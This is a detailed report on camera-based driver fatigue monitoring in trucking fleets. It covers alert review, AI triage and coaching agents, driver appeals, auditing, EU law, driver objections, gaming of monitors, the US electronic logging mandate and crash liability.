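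People also stop looking for problems the software does not flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that occasionally failed. Students without the aid responded to 97% of events, while those with it responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce. A dispatcher who used to notice a driver's slurred voice on the phone may start to assume the camera would have caught any impairment.

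A company can counter these habits by mixing in clips whose answers it already knows, as airport security does when it inserts images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Adding 14 known real events to the 56 daily clips would raise the share of clips showing real events from about 10% to 29%, which should keep reviewers attentive. Reviewing the added clips would take about seven minutes a day at 30 seconds each, and the company could measure how many real events each reviewer misses. The known clips must never trigger a call to a driver. Reviewers should also record their judgement before they see the software's label, and a second person should independently check a random sample of both confirmed and dismissed clips.

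Borderline clips need a separate rule. Operators told Higginson and colleagues that vendors tended to report 50/50 cases to be on the safe side. Reporting these cases makes sense when it leads to a phone call to check on the driver, but not when it leads to a mark on the driver's record. The reviewer should be able to choose "call, but do not record".

### Reviewers' working conditions and access to footage

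Reviewing clips takes little time in total, but somebody must be available all night. At 30 seconds each, 302 clips take two and a half hours a day and 56 take under half an hour, while staffing one seat around the clock requires more than four full-time people. Higginson and colleagues found that smaller companies therefore used outside services, such as 24-hour security firms working from a script, or dealt with alerts the next day, which is too late to help a driver who is falling asleep.

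A vendor's review centre spreads the cost over many fleets, but may push its staff to work too fast. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2022 that contract workers in India and Costa Rica reviewed thousands of clips per shift from Amazon's warehouse cameras. At that pace a reviewer has seconds to decide on each clip. Reviewers on night shifts also get tired, for the same reasons drivers do. Buyers should ask how many clips each person handles per hour, whether pay depends on speed, and how often staff get breaks.

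Drivers in Australia valued human review because they thought it reduced false alarms, but it also means that strangers see them in their cabs. A reviewer needs the clip, the truck number and a way to reach the dispatcher, but not the driver's name, address or licence number. According to CDLLife's *Fired fuel truck driver sues over whistleblower retaliation, in-cab monitoring*, former driver Rodrigo Garcia alleges in a lawsuit against Figueroa Tank Lines, a Californian fuel carrier, that several people at the company could see all these personal details, along with footage from inside the cabs, through a shared online portal.

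Companies need to enforce their access rules as well as write them down. In 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private footage from customers' cars with one another. A company can reduce this risk by logging each time someone views footage, blocking downloads and setting a date for deletion. NHVR also recommends telling drivers who any outside reviewers are, where they are based and what their job involves.

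### AI agents that coach drivers and sort events

In 2026, several vendors began giving parts of this work to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. The vendors use agents at different stages of the work, so the risks differ.

Some AI agents decide which alerts and events people see. Work Truck's *LightMetrics Introduces ΦFP AI Layer Filter for Safety Alerts* (2026) describes software that checks every safety alert before it reaches a manager. According to CCJ's *Lytx unveils agentic AI features for its all-in-one platforms* (2026), Lytx was testing an agent that sorts driving events around the clock so that staff review only some of them. The company's technology chief, Rajesh Rudraradhya, said the system makes recommendations and people make the final decisions. But staff can make those decisions only about events the agent shows them, so they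 can't overrule it when it leaves one out.

A filter like this could still be worth having. Suppose it removed 90% of the false alarms in the later fleet and 5% of the real events. Reviewers would get about 11 clips a day, half of them real, and would probably take them more seriously. But about nine of the roughly 1,360 clips discarded each month would show real events. A company can measure how many real events it is missing only by having people check some of the discarded clips.

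Other agents talk to the driver directly. *Introducing Samsara Coach* (Rabin, 2026) describes a voice agent that contacts a driver who shows persistent drowsiness, holds a short conversation, and may ask questions to help restore alertness. A Samsara manager told Transport Topics that the agent asks the driver to pull over and take a break (*Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching*). An agent has an advantage over a next-day review because it can call within seconds at any hour. But conversation may keep a tired driver on the road without making them fit to drive, and many drivers in the American trial already responded to alarms by talking on the phone. The agent also cannot promise that the driver will be paid for the rest or that the customer will accept a late delivery, unless the company has authorized it to do so.

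These products remove the most human work in coaching. Samsara's software sends lower-priority events straight to drivers for self-coaching, and one customer with nearly 1,000 drivers cut its daily coaching needs by 93%, according to Rabin. Netradyne's coaching agent picks the drivers who need attention, based on goals the manager sets, and prepares each session. Lockridge reported that another agent automatically compiles the record of a collision, including the driver's history, and sends it to "the right stakeholders." An old false alarm could therefore reach an insurer as part of a driver's history before anyone has checked it.

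The vendors are right that no team can watch every clip from a large fleet, and that an unread alert helps nobody. An agent that wrongly sends a driver a short video about following distance can do little harm. The company should let agents handle such cases but require a named person to approve anything that affects pay, shifts or employment, and anything sent outside the company. That person needs to see the original clip, because an agent's summary would repeat the agent's mistakes.

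### How drivers contest an alert

Complaints from Amazon delivery drivers show why drivers need a way to challenge the record. In Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021), drivers in several American states said their vans' Netradyne cameras recorded close following when another car cut in front, and distraction when they checked a mirror. A driver in Oklahoma said the cameras mistook yield signs for stop signs and, a few times, detected a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. In Fortune's *Amazon delivery driver breaks down AI surveillance in vans* (2023), a driver said a colleague received a phone violation for scratching his beard, and that they disputed it.

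These events counted towards weekly scores that determined bonuses for the small companies that deliver for Amazon and, at some of them, for drivers. To earn the top score, a company needed fewer than five distraction events per 100 routes. If a route takes ten hours, a camera with one false distraction alert per 100 hours would produce ten such events per 100 routes, so a company would miss the top score even if its drivers never looked away. Netradyne's actual false alert rate may be lower, but such a low threshold makes sense only if someone has measured that rate.

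Amazon said that accidents had fallen by 48% since it installed the cameras, and it had a process for appealing the events they flagged. A spokesperson told Vice that employees manually reviewed every appealed event, and the Washington Examiner's *Amazon's AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul* reported that successful appeals removed the event from the company's scorecard. But four drivers and the owner of one delivery company told Vice that appeals were usually impossible to win. The owner considered the process futile because there were so many events and so little chance of overturning one. One driver said that requests to see the flagged photos went unanswered. Even a correct review is of little use to drivers who cannot see the evidence or start an appeal themselves.

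A workable process has four parts:

1. The driver gets the clip within two days, with footage from before the event. A clip that starts after another car has cut in will make the driver look guilty.
2. The driver has two weeks to object, in writing or by phone. Any penalty waits until the appeal is over, although the company can still remove someone from duty for safety.
3. Someone who did not make the first decision reviews the clip and hears the driver's account, then gives written reasons within a week.
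4. If the driver wins, the company corrects the score, repays any lost bonus and tells everyone who received the original report.

Companies that rush this may dismiss a driver over an unverified alert. Figueroa fired Garcia, a trucker, three days after a written warning that accused him of using a phone and covering the camera. Garcia says the real reason was his complaints about unsafe equipment. Bloomberg Tax's *Fired Trucker AI Monitoring Suit Adds Twist to Liability Debate* (2026) reported in May that the case was pending, so nobody had established whether the alert about his phone use was correct. An independent review of the clip before the dismissal might have settled that question.

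Managers can also infer more from a camera than the evidence supports. Cooper Grace Ward (2017), an Australian law firm, describes a driver whose employer dismissed him for allegedly tampering with the camera. The driver pointed out that the truck had stood unattended for long periods that day, and the Fair Work Commission found the dismissal unfair. Toten describes another Australian case, in which an employer dismissed a driver in a two-minute meeting in a car park, partly for covering a fatigue camera while he rinsed his mouth. The commission accepted that covering the camera was a valid reason for dismissal, but the employer lost because of how it carried out the dismissal.

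Appeals also help show how well the detector works. If drivers win most appeals about stop signs, the company should switch off that alert until the vendor fixes it. A low number of appeals is harder to interpret because drivers may have given up on appealing.

### Auditing a system in use

Fleets have to do most of this checking themselves, because aftermarket systems still have no standard test. Suppliers and fleet operators told Deans and colleagues that they didn't expect one for several years. NHVR suggests reviewing alerts about once a week for coaching, and reporting trends every quarter. Those reviews cover only the events the system flagged, so an audit also has to look for events it missed.

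Random footage seldom contains missed drowsiness, so a faster way to find misses is to run a second, more sensitive setting that records events without alerting the driver. If the normal alarm sounds after the eyes have been closed for 1.5 seconds, the silent setting could record closures of one second, and reviewers could check the extra clips for drowsiness. They should also look at the minutes before every unexplained lane departure or collision. NHVR recommends asking drivers to report times when they felt tired but got no alert. This costs nothing and can also reveal a broken camera.

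The company needs to recheck the monitor with every software update. It can keep a library of a few hundred clips with agreed answers and ask the vendor to run the old and new versions on them. The library must include events that the old version missed. If it contains only events that the old version flagged, that version will score 100% and no update can score higher. The company can then install the update in a tenth of its trucks for two weeks and compare their false alarms and confirmed events with those in the rest of the fleet.

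Subgroup results show whether the system works worse for some drivers. A driver who works 200 hours a month should get about two false alarms. Fewer than one driver in 500 would get eight or more by chance, so anyone who does probably has a face, glasses or a seat position that the camera misreads. The company should fix the cause and remove those alerts from the driver's record. Counting each driver's false alarms requires no data on race or health, but it doesn't identify drivers whose real events the camera misses.

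The audit also needs a log of overridden alerts, including those where a reviewer dismissed the clip and those where a dispatcher let the driver continue. Each entry should give the time, the person who overrode the alert and the reason. The most useful entries are those followed by another fatigue alert in the same shift. If one dispatcher accounts for most of these, that dispatcher may be poorly trained or under too much pressure from customers.

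The company should decide in advance when it will switch the system off, because managers who have paid for cameras will find reasons to keep them. Reasonable triggers include a false-alarm rate three times the tested level for a week, a sharp fall in detection after an update, or a leak of footage. The company can often stop sending reports to managers but keep the alarm in the cab running. Drivers may be relying on that alarm, so if it fails, NHVR recommends telling them as soon as possible and adding other precautions for the trip.

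### Legal duties in the European Union

EU law requires, or will require, much of this procedure. Since February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has banned systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover fatigue detection, because the Act's preamble classes fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and gives the example of systems that detect tired pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The rule therefore allows a camera that reports closed eyes, but probably not one that tells a manager that a driver looks angry or unhappy. Vendors can add emotion detection in an update, which is another reason to check each update.

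The Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour or performance as high-risk. An alarm that warns only the driver probably falls outside this category. A system that ranks drivers or helps decide whom to dismiss almost certainly falls inside it. Employers that use a high-risk system will have to:

- tell workers and their representatives before they start using it;
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule it;
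- monitor how it works and suspend it if it presents a serious risk;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

The maker must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or stop it. Workers will also gain a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, so cameras that a fleet buys now may stay outside the rules for years.

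The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles drivers to get a copy of footage of themselves, normally within a month of asking, and to have inaccurate records corrected. Employers usually have to assess the risks to workers' privacy before introducing such monitoring. They can seldom rely on consent, because a worker who fears losing the job cannot freely refuse. The consent forms that Amazon's American drivers signed would therefore do little to make the monitoring lawful in Europe.

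The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can generally demand human intervention, give their own account and contest the result. A company cannot avoid this rule by adding a token reviewer. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts by automated decision, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's risk score if a trucking company dismisses whoever ranks last.

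Drivers who work through digital platforms have more specific rights. Under an EU directive that member states had to adopt into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must decide whether to suspend or terminate a worker's account. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. That deadline does not apply to trucking companies that employ their drivers directly, but they could easily meet it because they handle far fewer cases than a large platform.

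## Dealing with resistance and gaming

Monitoring works only if drivers and their managers cooperate, and both may have reasons not to. A driver's right to see footage or contest an alert means little if the driver has covered the camera or a manager has told the driver to ignore alerts.

### What truck drivers object to

ATRI surveyed about 2,100 American truck drivers for its 2023 report *Issues and Opportunities with Driver-Facing Cameras*. The 650 who already had such a camera gave it an average of 2.24 out of 10, according to FleetOwner's *ATRI identifies ways carriers can improve driver-facing camera approval* (2023). Wendt puts the score at 2.6, but ATRI (2023) used 2.24 in its press release. Only 2.24 is consistent with ATRI's calculation, reported in Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* (2023), that drivers rated road-facing cameras 266% higher than driver-facing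 ones, at 8.19.

Drivers' objections depend on where the camera points. A road-facing camera can prove that someone else ran a red light. But one driver worried that a camera inside the cab would show him taking a drink at the moment of a crash, and that lawyers or his own company would then blame him.

Drivers rated the cameras lowest on protecting privacy, giving 1.58 to cameras that record continuously and 1.86 to those that save footage only around an event. Some drivers said managers had questioned them about footage from their time off. ATRI considered such cases rare but thought they contributed to drivers' strong feelings about privacy.

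Women rated the protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did, according to FleetOwner (Wendt gives 24%). Several women reported voyeurism, comments about their appearance and sexual harassment by the employees who reviewed the footage. The press accounts don't give a number, so we can't calculate a rate from them, but the complaints show a serious drawback of human review.

Approval was 87% higher at companies that used the footage for all three preventive purposes in the survey: coaching drivers, training them and improving safety programmes. That is encouraging, but approval there was still low, because the overall average was 2.24 and drivers at these companies can hardly have averaged much more than 4. A company that trains its drivers well probably also treats them better in other ways, so the footage policy may not explain the whole difference.

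Fewer than a quarter of respondents suggested improvements. The most popular idea, apparently from 18.8% of those who did, was to view footage only after a crash. Another 16.7% wanted the camera off whenever the truck was not moving, and 11.6% wanted less nitpicking. Only 3.3% thought that better communication alone would improve acceptance, so a company presentation is unlikely to be enough to win drivers over.

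The most popular request would also rule out coaching, which has the best evidence of any use of the footage. Drivers may be reacting to bad coaching. ATRI warns that coaching about trivial matters can be worse than none if it leads drivers to disregard safety policies, and suggests focusing on serious or repeated behaviour.

*Fleet-based Driver Monitoring Systems* (Camden, Glenn and colleagues, 2022) reports similar complaints from four focus groups at Virginia Tech. Of the 24 participants, 13 drove commercial vehicles such as trucks and 11 drove other vehicles for work. Over half complained of fault-finding, such as criticism for eating a granola bar at the wheel. One driver had seen safety staff show a colleague's mistake to everyone. Another had heard from the company that the camera recorded only after a trigger, then found out in the boss's office that it was recording on a 30-day loop.

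A camera that can save the ten seconds before a crash must already have been recording, even if it soon overwrites the images. Drivers therefore have some reason to say that cameras record all the time, although Camden and colleagues call this a misconception because the system normally saves and uploads video only after an event. A company that tells drivers "it only records events" will lose their trust when they realize the camera is always recording.

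### Why Subaru owners accept a similar camera

Car owners are far more positive. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 American owners of cars with an infrared camera that monitors the driver for distraction and drowsiness. Of these owners, 87% usually drove with the system on and 70% wanted it again. Only 4% had turned it off in their saved settings.

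Better accuracy does not seem to be the reason. Among owners who had received a drowsiness alert in the past 30 days, 81% said they had received one when they were not drowsy, and only 12% when they were about to fall asleep. Owners also complained of distraction alerts while changing lanes. Some complaints were misunderstandings, since 37% of owners counted alerts as false when they had been looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls. But a Subaru owner hears only a few beeps after a false alarm, while a truck driver may lose a bonus or have an awkward conversation with a manager.

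Who sees the data is therefore probably part of the explanation. The Subaru system warns the driver, while a fleet camera usually also reports to the employer. In ATRI's survey, 64% of drivers thought safety directors should have access to footage, and 47% thought drivers should. Drivers least wanted executives and dispatchers to see it. A dispatcher who has to arrange a rest stop needs to know about a drowsiness alert but doesn't need to watch the video.

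Whether drivers have a choice also matters. Subaru owners bought the car and can switch the system off, whereas a truck driver who dislikes the camera may have to find another job. The driver may also sleep in the cab. "Our personal space is just like a home," one driver told ATRI, adding that owning the truck did not give a company the right to point a camera at him.

The two surveys cannot show how much each of these differences matters. Their figures are also not directly comparable, because people may drive with a system on without approving of it. The Subaru system usually comes back on whenever the car starts, so the 87% includes people who never bothered to turn it off. Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru emailed completed the survey, most respondents were men over 60, and Subaru helped design the questions. A better test would compare long-haul drivers with local drivers who sleep at home,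 with both groups working for the same company under the same camera policy.

Some truck drivers accept employer monitoring. The Australian drivers whom Higginson and colleagues interviewed valued human review and could stop to rest without asking. These drivers may not be typical, since their companies were early adopters willing to talk to researchers, and interviews cannot show what share of drivers approve. Still, drivers may accept a report to the company more easily when it leads to a break than when it leads to a reprimand.

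For its follow-up study, ATRI (2026) asked companies to submit figures by 24 July 2026 from one year before and one year after they fully deployed cameras. ATRI also plans a separate survey of fleets without cameras, which could provide a comparison group. In early December 2026 it still listed no results. The study covers safety and company practice, so it will probably not update the 2023 approval scores. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study* (2026) mentions growing acceptance since 2023 but describes the evidence as anecdotal.

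### The dispute over surveillance

Karen Levy of Cornell University makes one of the fullest cases against this kind of monitoring in *Data Driven* (2022), her book on how digital surveillance is changing truckers' work. *Labor Under Many Eyes*, a summary of her argument, starts with the electronic logging devices that the United States has required since 2017 to record drivers' working hours.

Levy compares that rule to ordering every worker to get a phone that makes calls. Almost every phone on sale also has a camera and tracks its location, so in practice the order would give everyone a smartphone. Trucking companies likewise often bought the required logger as part of a larger system that tracks speed, fuel, routes and sometimes the driver's eyelids. Insurers and firms that sell services to truckers want the data too. The government, employers and other companies have different goals,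 but each one's monitoring makes the others' easier, which Levy calls "surveillance interoperability".

Her second objection is about dignity. Many drivers chose the job for its independence, and Levy told Land Line in *‘Data Driven’ explores use of Big Brother in trucking* that they did not want to be "treated like a child or like a criminal". She argues that monitoring drives out experienced drivers, who tend to have the best safety records, and younger, less safe drivers replace them.

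The evidence on quitting is mixed. Camden and colleagues cite an industry poll in which 90% of drivers said they would not accept a job at a company with driver-facing cameras. But when the trucking company Sharp Transport installed cameras, only three of its 150 drivers quit. This suggests that drivers threaten to leave more often than they actually do, though one company is weak evidence and its figure excludes people who never applied because of the cameras.

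Levy also thinks monitoring addresses the wrong cause. According to Reboot's *Data Driven ft. Karen Levy*, she considers long waits to load and unload the most likely source of fatigue, and reducing them a more logical remedy. This is a strong argument against relying on cameras alone, but a weaker one against using them at all, because shorter waits would not help a driver whose baby kept him up all night.

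Employers and safety advocates reply that other people on the road also have an interest besides the truck driver's privacy, since they have no say in whether the driver beside them is awake. Camden and colleagues add that a road-facing camera shows a near-crash but not what the driver was doing, so managers without a driver-facing camera have to guess. Employers also want footage that clears their drivers of blame, and legal and insurance experts see some value in it too.

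Advocates' largest estimates of lives saved should be treated with caution. Camden and colleagues cite a calculation that video monitoring with coaching could save 801 lives a year if every large American truck and bus had it. That figure is extrapolated from FMCSA's 2010 study of two companies, in which the fall in collisions could easily have been due to chance. They also cite an estimate of 112 to 293 lives. They report that eight of nine companies that had cut crashes by 32% to 66% used video and coaching, but researchers chose those companies because their crashes had fallen, and the companies had also made other safety improvements.

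Even the lower estimates, if they are right, would justify a good deal of inconvenience, but not every feature that comes with the camera. A company can detect closed eyes and get a tired driver off the road without recording the cab at night, letting executives browse the footage, or selling the data.

### How drivers and managers game the system

The crudest way to game a monitor is to block its sensor. Camden and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that drivers who see no benefit in a monitor are likely to tamper with it or quit. Blocking is relatively easy to notice because the data stop or look strange, but a blocked camera can be hard to distinguish from a dirty or broken one.

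It is harder to notice when a driver satisfies the measure without driving more safely. A system that times long looks away from the road gives a driver a reason to take more short ones. A driver who skips mirror checks to avoid false alarms, as some may have done in the American drowsiness trial, becomes less safe. Drivers of partly automated cars also adapt to attention reminders. They may not intend to cheat, since people learn which movements stop the buzzing.

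A driver can also shift risk to something the system does not measure. If a company records working hours but not speed, a driver who is short of time can go faster. The manager may then see fewer violations and conclude that the fleet has become safer.

Managers may also be tempted to press a tired driver to continue, alter a record or make an alert less sensitive because it makes the depot look bad. Raising an alert's threshold can sensibly reduce false alarms, but it would also let a manager quickly improve the depot's figures. There seems to be no published data on how often managers do this.

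FMCSA's *Attitudes of Truck Drivers and Carriers* (2014) reports interviews with drivers at truck stops and an online survey of companies, both conducted before electronic logs became compulsory. Five per cent of companies admitted asking their average driver to work while fatigued at least once a month. The true share is probably higher, since managers have little reason to confess to this.

The researchers studied whether electronic logs made harassment worse, because in 2011 a court had struck down an earlier logging rule for ignoring that question. They concluded that the evidence did not support a link. Only 2% of drivers with electronic logs reported harassment that they linked to the device's recording of hours.

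Some of the detailed results are less reassuring. 37% of drivers with electronic logs said their company interrupted their time off at a bad moment at least once a month, compared with 23% of those with paper logs. Drivers with electronic logs were also twice as likely (39% against 19%) to have experienced at least one of four events concerning how the company logged their work. The gap was largely due to companies changing the driver's recorded duty status or asking why a truck was not moving. The devices may not have caused these differences, because companies that chose to buy them may have managed drivers more closely anyway. Drivers with electronic logs were also more likely to be paid for delays caused by customers.

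Companies can improve a safety score without changing how anyone drives. They can ask FMCSA to disregard certain crashes that they could not have prevented. Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, reports a study in which companies with one truck disputed 23 of their 15,935 crashes, while companies with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of 8,291, making the large companies over 60 times as likely to dispute a crash. The adjustment made large companies look 25% safer relative to independent drivers, but the adjusted figures predicted future crashes no better than figures that included all crashes. Even if every dispute was honest, companies with staff to file disputes had an advantage, and since 2024 companies have been able to support their disputes with camera footage.

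### What happened when the United States required electronic logs

The best evidence of shifting risk comes from the electronic logging rule. An electronic logging device records when the truck is moving, so drivers find it harder to hide driving hours than with a paper logbook. The rule took effect on 18 December 2017, and strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018. The government had predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

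In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested the effect using crash counts and data from millions of roadside inspections. The data ran from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Many of the largest companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these companies as a control group and compared changes in their results with changes in small companies' results. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a harsh winter.

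Drivers did comply better with the limits on working hours. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' own summary in MHL News, reports that before enforcement began, inspectors found intentional violations such as false logs in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. The share fell to 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement, a drop of 43% overall.

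Crashes and unsafe driving did not follow. The next table compares unadjusted figures for roughly the first eight months of 2018 with those for the same months of 2017.

| Change in weekly count | Owner-operators | Two to six trucks | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-driving violations | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Crashes | +11.6% | Similar rise | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

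Unsafe driving here includes speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. The rule did not cause the whole 43% increase among owner-operators. If the increase without the rule would have been 6.5%, as at large companies, the owner-operators' relative increase was about 35%. The University of Arkansas summary gives 26% for companies with a single truck, presumably after further adjustments.

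The result for crashes is less certain. The university's press release, *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, emphasised the 11.6% rise, but more freight or more small companies could have caused part of it. After allowing for such changes, Scott and colleagues concluded that small companies' crashes did not fall relative to large companies' and may have risen.

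They attribute this to drivers hurrying. Most of these drivers are paid by the mile or the load, so a strict limit on hours cuts their income unless they cover the distance faster. A driver with five hours left to cover 300 miles must average 60 mph. If a warehouse delay uses up half an hour, the driver must average 67 mph. With a paper log, the driver might have hidden the half-hour instead. In an industry survey that Levy cites, 78% of drivers said that since the rule they had felt more pressure to drive when they thought it better to stop, though she notes that the sample was not representative.

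Others in the industry dispute parts of the study. Steve Bryan, who headed the data firm Vigillo, said in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement began with the eight months after. The rule already applied during more than three months of his "before" period, and the two periods covered different seasons. He also counted only speeding and did not separate small companies from large ones. His figures give reason to doubt that speeding rose everywhere, but they do not show that small companies' drivers became safer.

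Some critics told the researchers that crashes caused by fatigue would be a better measure. Andrew Balthrop, one of the researchers, replied that these are difficult to identify and that fatigue is not the only factor, because the rule also gives drivers a reason to rush. Both points are fair, since the rule could have prevented some fatigue crashes while causing other crashes through speeding, and no one could tell from the total number of crashes.

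In *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, officials of the Truckload Carriers Association also objected to the idea that the rule's main goal was to reduce crashes. But the government had justified the rule partly by forecasting fewer crashes, so it is reasonable to judge the rule by that forecast.

The study has other limits: it covers less than nine months after the rule began, includes only violations that officers recorded, and is about a logger rather than a camera. A camera system that measures speed and following distance would leave drivers fewer ways to make up time, but they would have the same incentive to do so. A company that starts ordering tired drivers to take breaks should compare their speeds after those breaks with their speeds on ordinary trips.

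### Remedies and what they cost

Tamper detection is the obvious response to a blocked camera, but a company that relies on it may falsely accuse drivers of covering the lens. The example fleet described earlier drives 5,000 hours a day. If the system wrongly reported a blocked lens once per 1,000 hours, the company would get five false reports a day. If two drivers a day really covered the camera, five of the seven reports would be wrong. The company should therefore inspect the camera first, and discipline the driver only after someone has ruled out dirt, glare and faults.

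A mechanical shutter, which many drivers told ATRI they would like, could make this simpler. Drivers could close it when off duty and would open it before setting off. The company would then only need to ask about a shutter that was closed while the truck was moving. The camera would not record a theft or an assault in the cab while the shutter was closed, so drivers should be free to leave it open.

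Privacy during rest has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks of any remedy, because a drowsiness monitor can't prevent a crash when the truck is parked. ATRI recommends switching driver-facing cameras off whenever the truck is parked and telling drivers when the cameras are on, according to *Truckers not fans of driver-facing cameras due to privacy concerns*. In the Virginia Tech focus groups, eight of the 13 commercial drivers wanted a red or green light to show whether the camera was recording. The light has to be accurate, because drivers will eventually find out if it goes off while the camera is still storing images in temporary memory.

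Recording only around events is a limited concession to drivers. Overall approval of the cameras was 22% higher among drivers with event-based cameras than among those with continuous ones, but it was still very low. Event-based recording also makes it harder to audit the system for missed drowsiness. A company could keep a small random sample of driving time for the audit, let only the auditor see it, and delete it after a month. It would have to tell drivers about the sample, and some would object.

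Using several measures at once makes gaming harder, though how the company combines them matters. Suppose an eye camera and a steering monitor each give one false alarm per 100 hours, at different times. If either can trigger an alert, false alarms double to two per 100 hours. If both must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but a driver can defeat the system by defeating either monitor. It makes more sense to let either one warn the driver and require a person to confirm the event before it goes on the record.

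More measures also mean more surveillance, which drivers dislike. A company can avoid some of this by checking records it already has, such as insurance claims, vehicle damage and traffic fines. If alerts for phone use fall by 90% and claims stay the same for two years, drivers may have learned to avoid alerts without driving more safely. Managers' bonuses should not depend on alert counts at all, because managers can often change the settings that trigger alerts.

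A written agreement with drivers could settle many of these points before cameras are installed. Some drivers in ATRI's survey proposed legally binding contracts or outside auditors. Three commercial drivers in the Virginia Tech groups suggested a board that includes drivers to review discipline based on footage. Many pilots already have stronger protection through their airlines' trusted intermediaries.

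A useful agreement would list the permitted uses of footage, who may see it and when the company must delete it. It would also require the company to give notice before adding a feature or changing a threshold. Most importantly, it should include a penalty for breaking the rules, such as a ban on disciplining anyone with footage that managers obtained outside them. That ban would sometimes protect a driver who had done something wrong. The agreement would also slow down changes, and a small company may have no union or other body to negotiate with.

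Companies need separate safeguards against harassment by reviewers. Drivers, insurers and legal experts all told ATRI that mainly safety managers should have access to the footage. Companies should also check for people who repeatedly open one driver's clips without a safety reason, and let drivers complain to someone outside the department that reviews the footage. The focus groups also suggested using outside reviewers, which would prevent supervisors from watching drivers they know but would not prevent voyeurism by strangers.

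Some drivers asked for a chance to correct their behaviour before the system reported it to management. That is reasonable for a glance at a phone, and it would reduce the nitpicking that drivers complain about. It is a bad idea for drowsiness, because a warning alone often fails to stop a tired driver from driving on.

Paying drivers to rest most directly addresses their reason for gaming the system. In the example fleet, reviewers would at first confirm about 252 drowsiness events a day. If each led to a half-hour break that cost $18 in pay, the company would spend about $4,500 a day, or $9 per truck. Once events fell to six a day, it would spend $108 a day, or about 22 cents per truck. Longer stops would cost more. Paying drivers while they wait to load would also cost more, but it would give the company a reason to press its customers to shorten the waits that Levy blames for much of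 the fatigue.

Managers need to be checked too. The log of overridden alerts should also cover muted alerts and changed thresholds, and someone who is not responsible for deliveries should approve each change. Drivers also need a way to report pressure to keep driving without going through the dispatcher who pressured them. These measures cost little, but they take some control away from the managers who usually choose and buy the system.

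## Settling who is liable

After a crash, the alerts, clips and override logs from a monitoring system can help decide who pays. American lawsuits over truck crashes mostly rely on state law, but the main doctrines are similar across the country. Under *respondeat superior*, a company pays for harm that its employee negligently causes at work, even if the company did nothing wrong. Negligent supervision covers the company's own failings, such as keeping a driver on the road when it knew or should have known the driver was dangerous. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defect in its product injures someone.

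### One crash, five sets of facts

Suppose an employed truck driver in Texas falls asleep at 3 a.m. and hits a parked car with a family inside. The table shows what each party might owe the family under Texas law.

| What happened | Driver | Employer | Camera vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system warned the driver, who went on | Negligence, perhaps punitive damages | Employer's responsibility | Probably nothing |
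| It warned the company and nobody acted | Negligence | Employer's responsibility and negligent supervision, perhaps punitive damages | Probably nothing |
| It missed the event | Negligence | Employer's responsibility | Product liability, but hard to prove |
| The driver had disabled it | Negligence, perhaps punitive damages | Employer's responsibility, and negligent supervision if it ignored signs of tampering | Probably nothing |
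| The company never bought it | Negligence | Employer's responsibility, and its own negligence if a careful company would have bought one | Nothing |

The employer could be liable in every row because the driver was at work. The monitoring evidence mainly affects whether the family can also blame the company's own conduct and seek punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In Texas, these require gross negligence, which means the defendant knew of an extreme risk and went ahead anyway.

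If a driver ignores an alarm, that knowledge is easier to prove. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas considered a similar crash in *Malone v. Spence* (2023). The driver hit parked vehicles in which a couple were sleeping, and told paramedics that he had fallen asleep at the wheel. Hours earlier, his exhausted co-driver had suggested staying at a truck stop until dawn, but he said he was doing "very well". The court let the gross-negligence claims against him and his company go forward. An alarm at 3:10 a.m. would have made it harder for him to argue that he still felt fine.

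Disabling the camera can have serious consequences for the driver and the company. WorkSafe WA's *Transport company fined $40,000 over fatigue safety system breach* describes a case in Western Australia in which a contractor's driver deliberately moved the camera in his cab so that it no longer worked properly. In October 2017 his truck overturned and caught fire, killing a second driver who was asleep behind the seats. The system had logged 465 camera misalignments in that truck over the previous eight weeks. Centurion Transport, which had hired the contractor and paid for the camera, did nothing about them.

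The driver received three years and four months in prison for dangerous driving causing death. Centurion pleaded guilty to failing to provide a safe work environment, and a court fined it A$40,000. The prosecution did not allege that the company had caused the death. Centurion owed the contractor's drivers this duty with or without a camera, but the log made its failure easy to prove.

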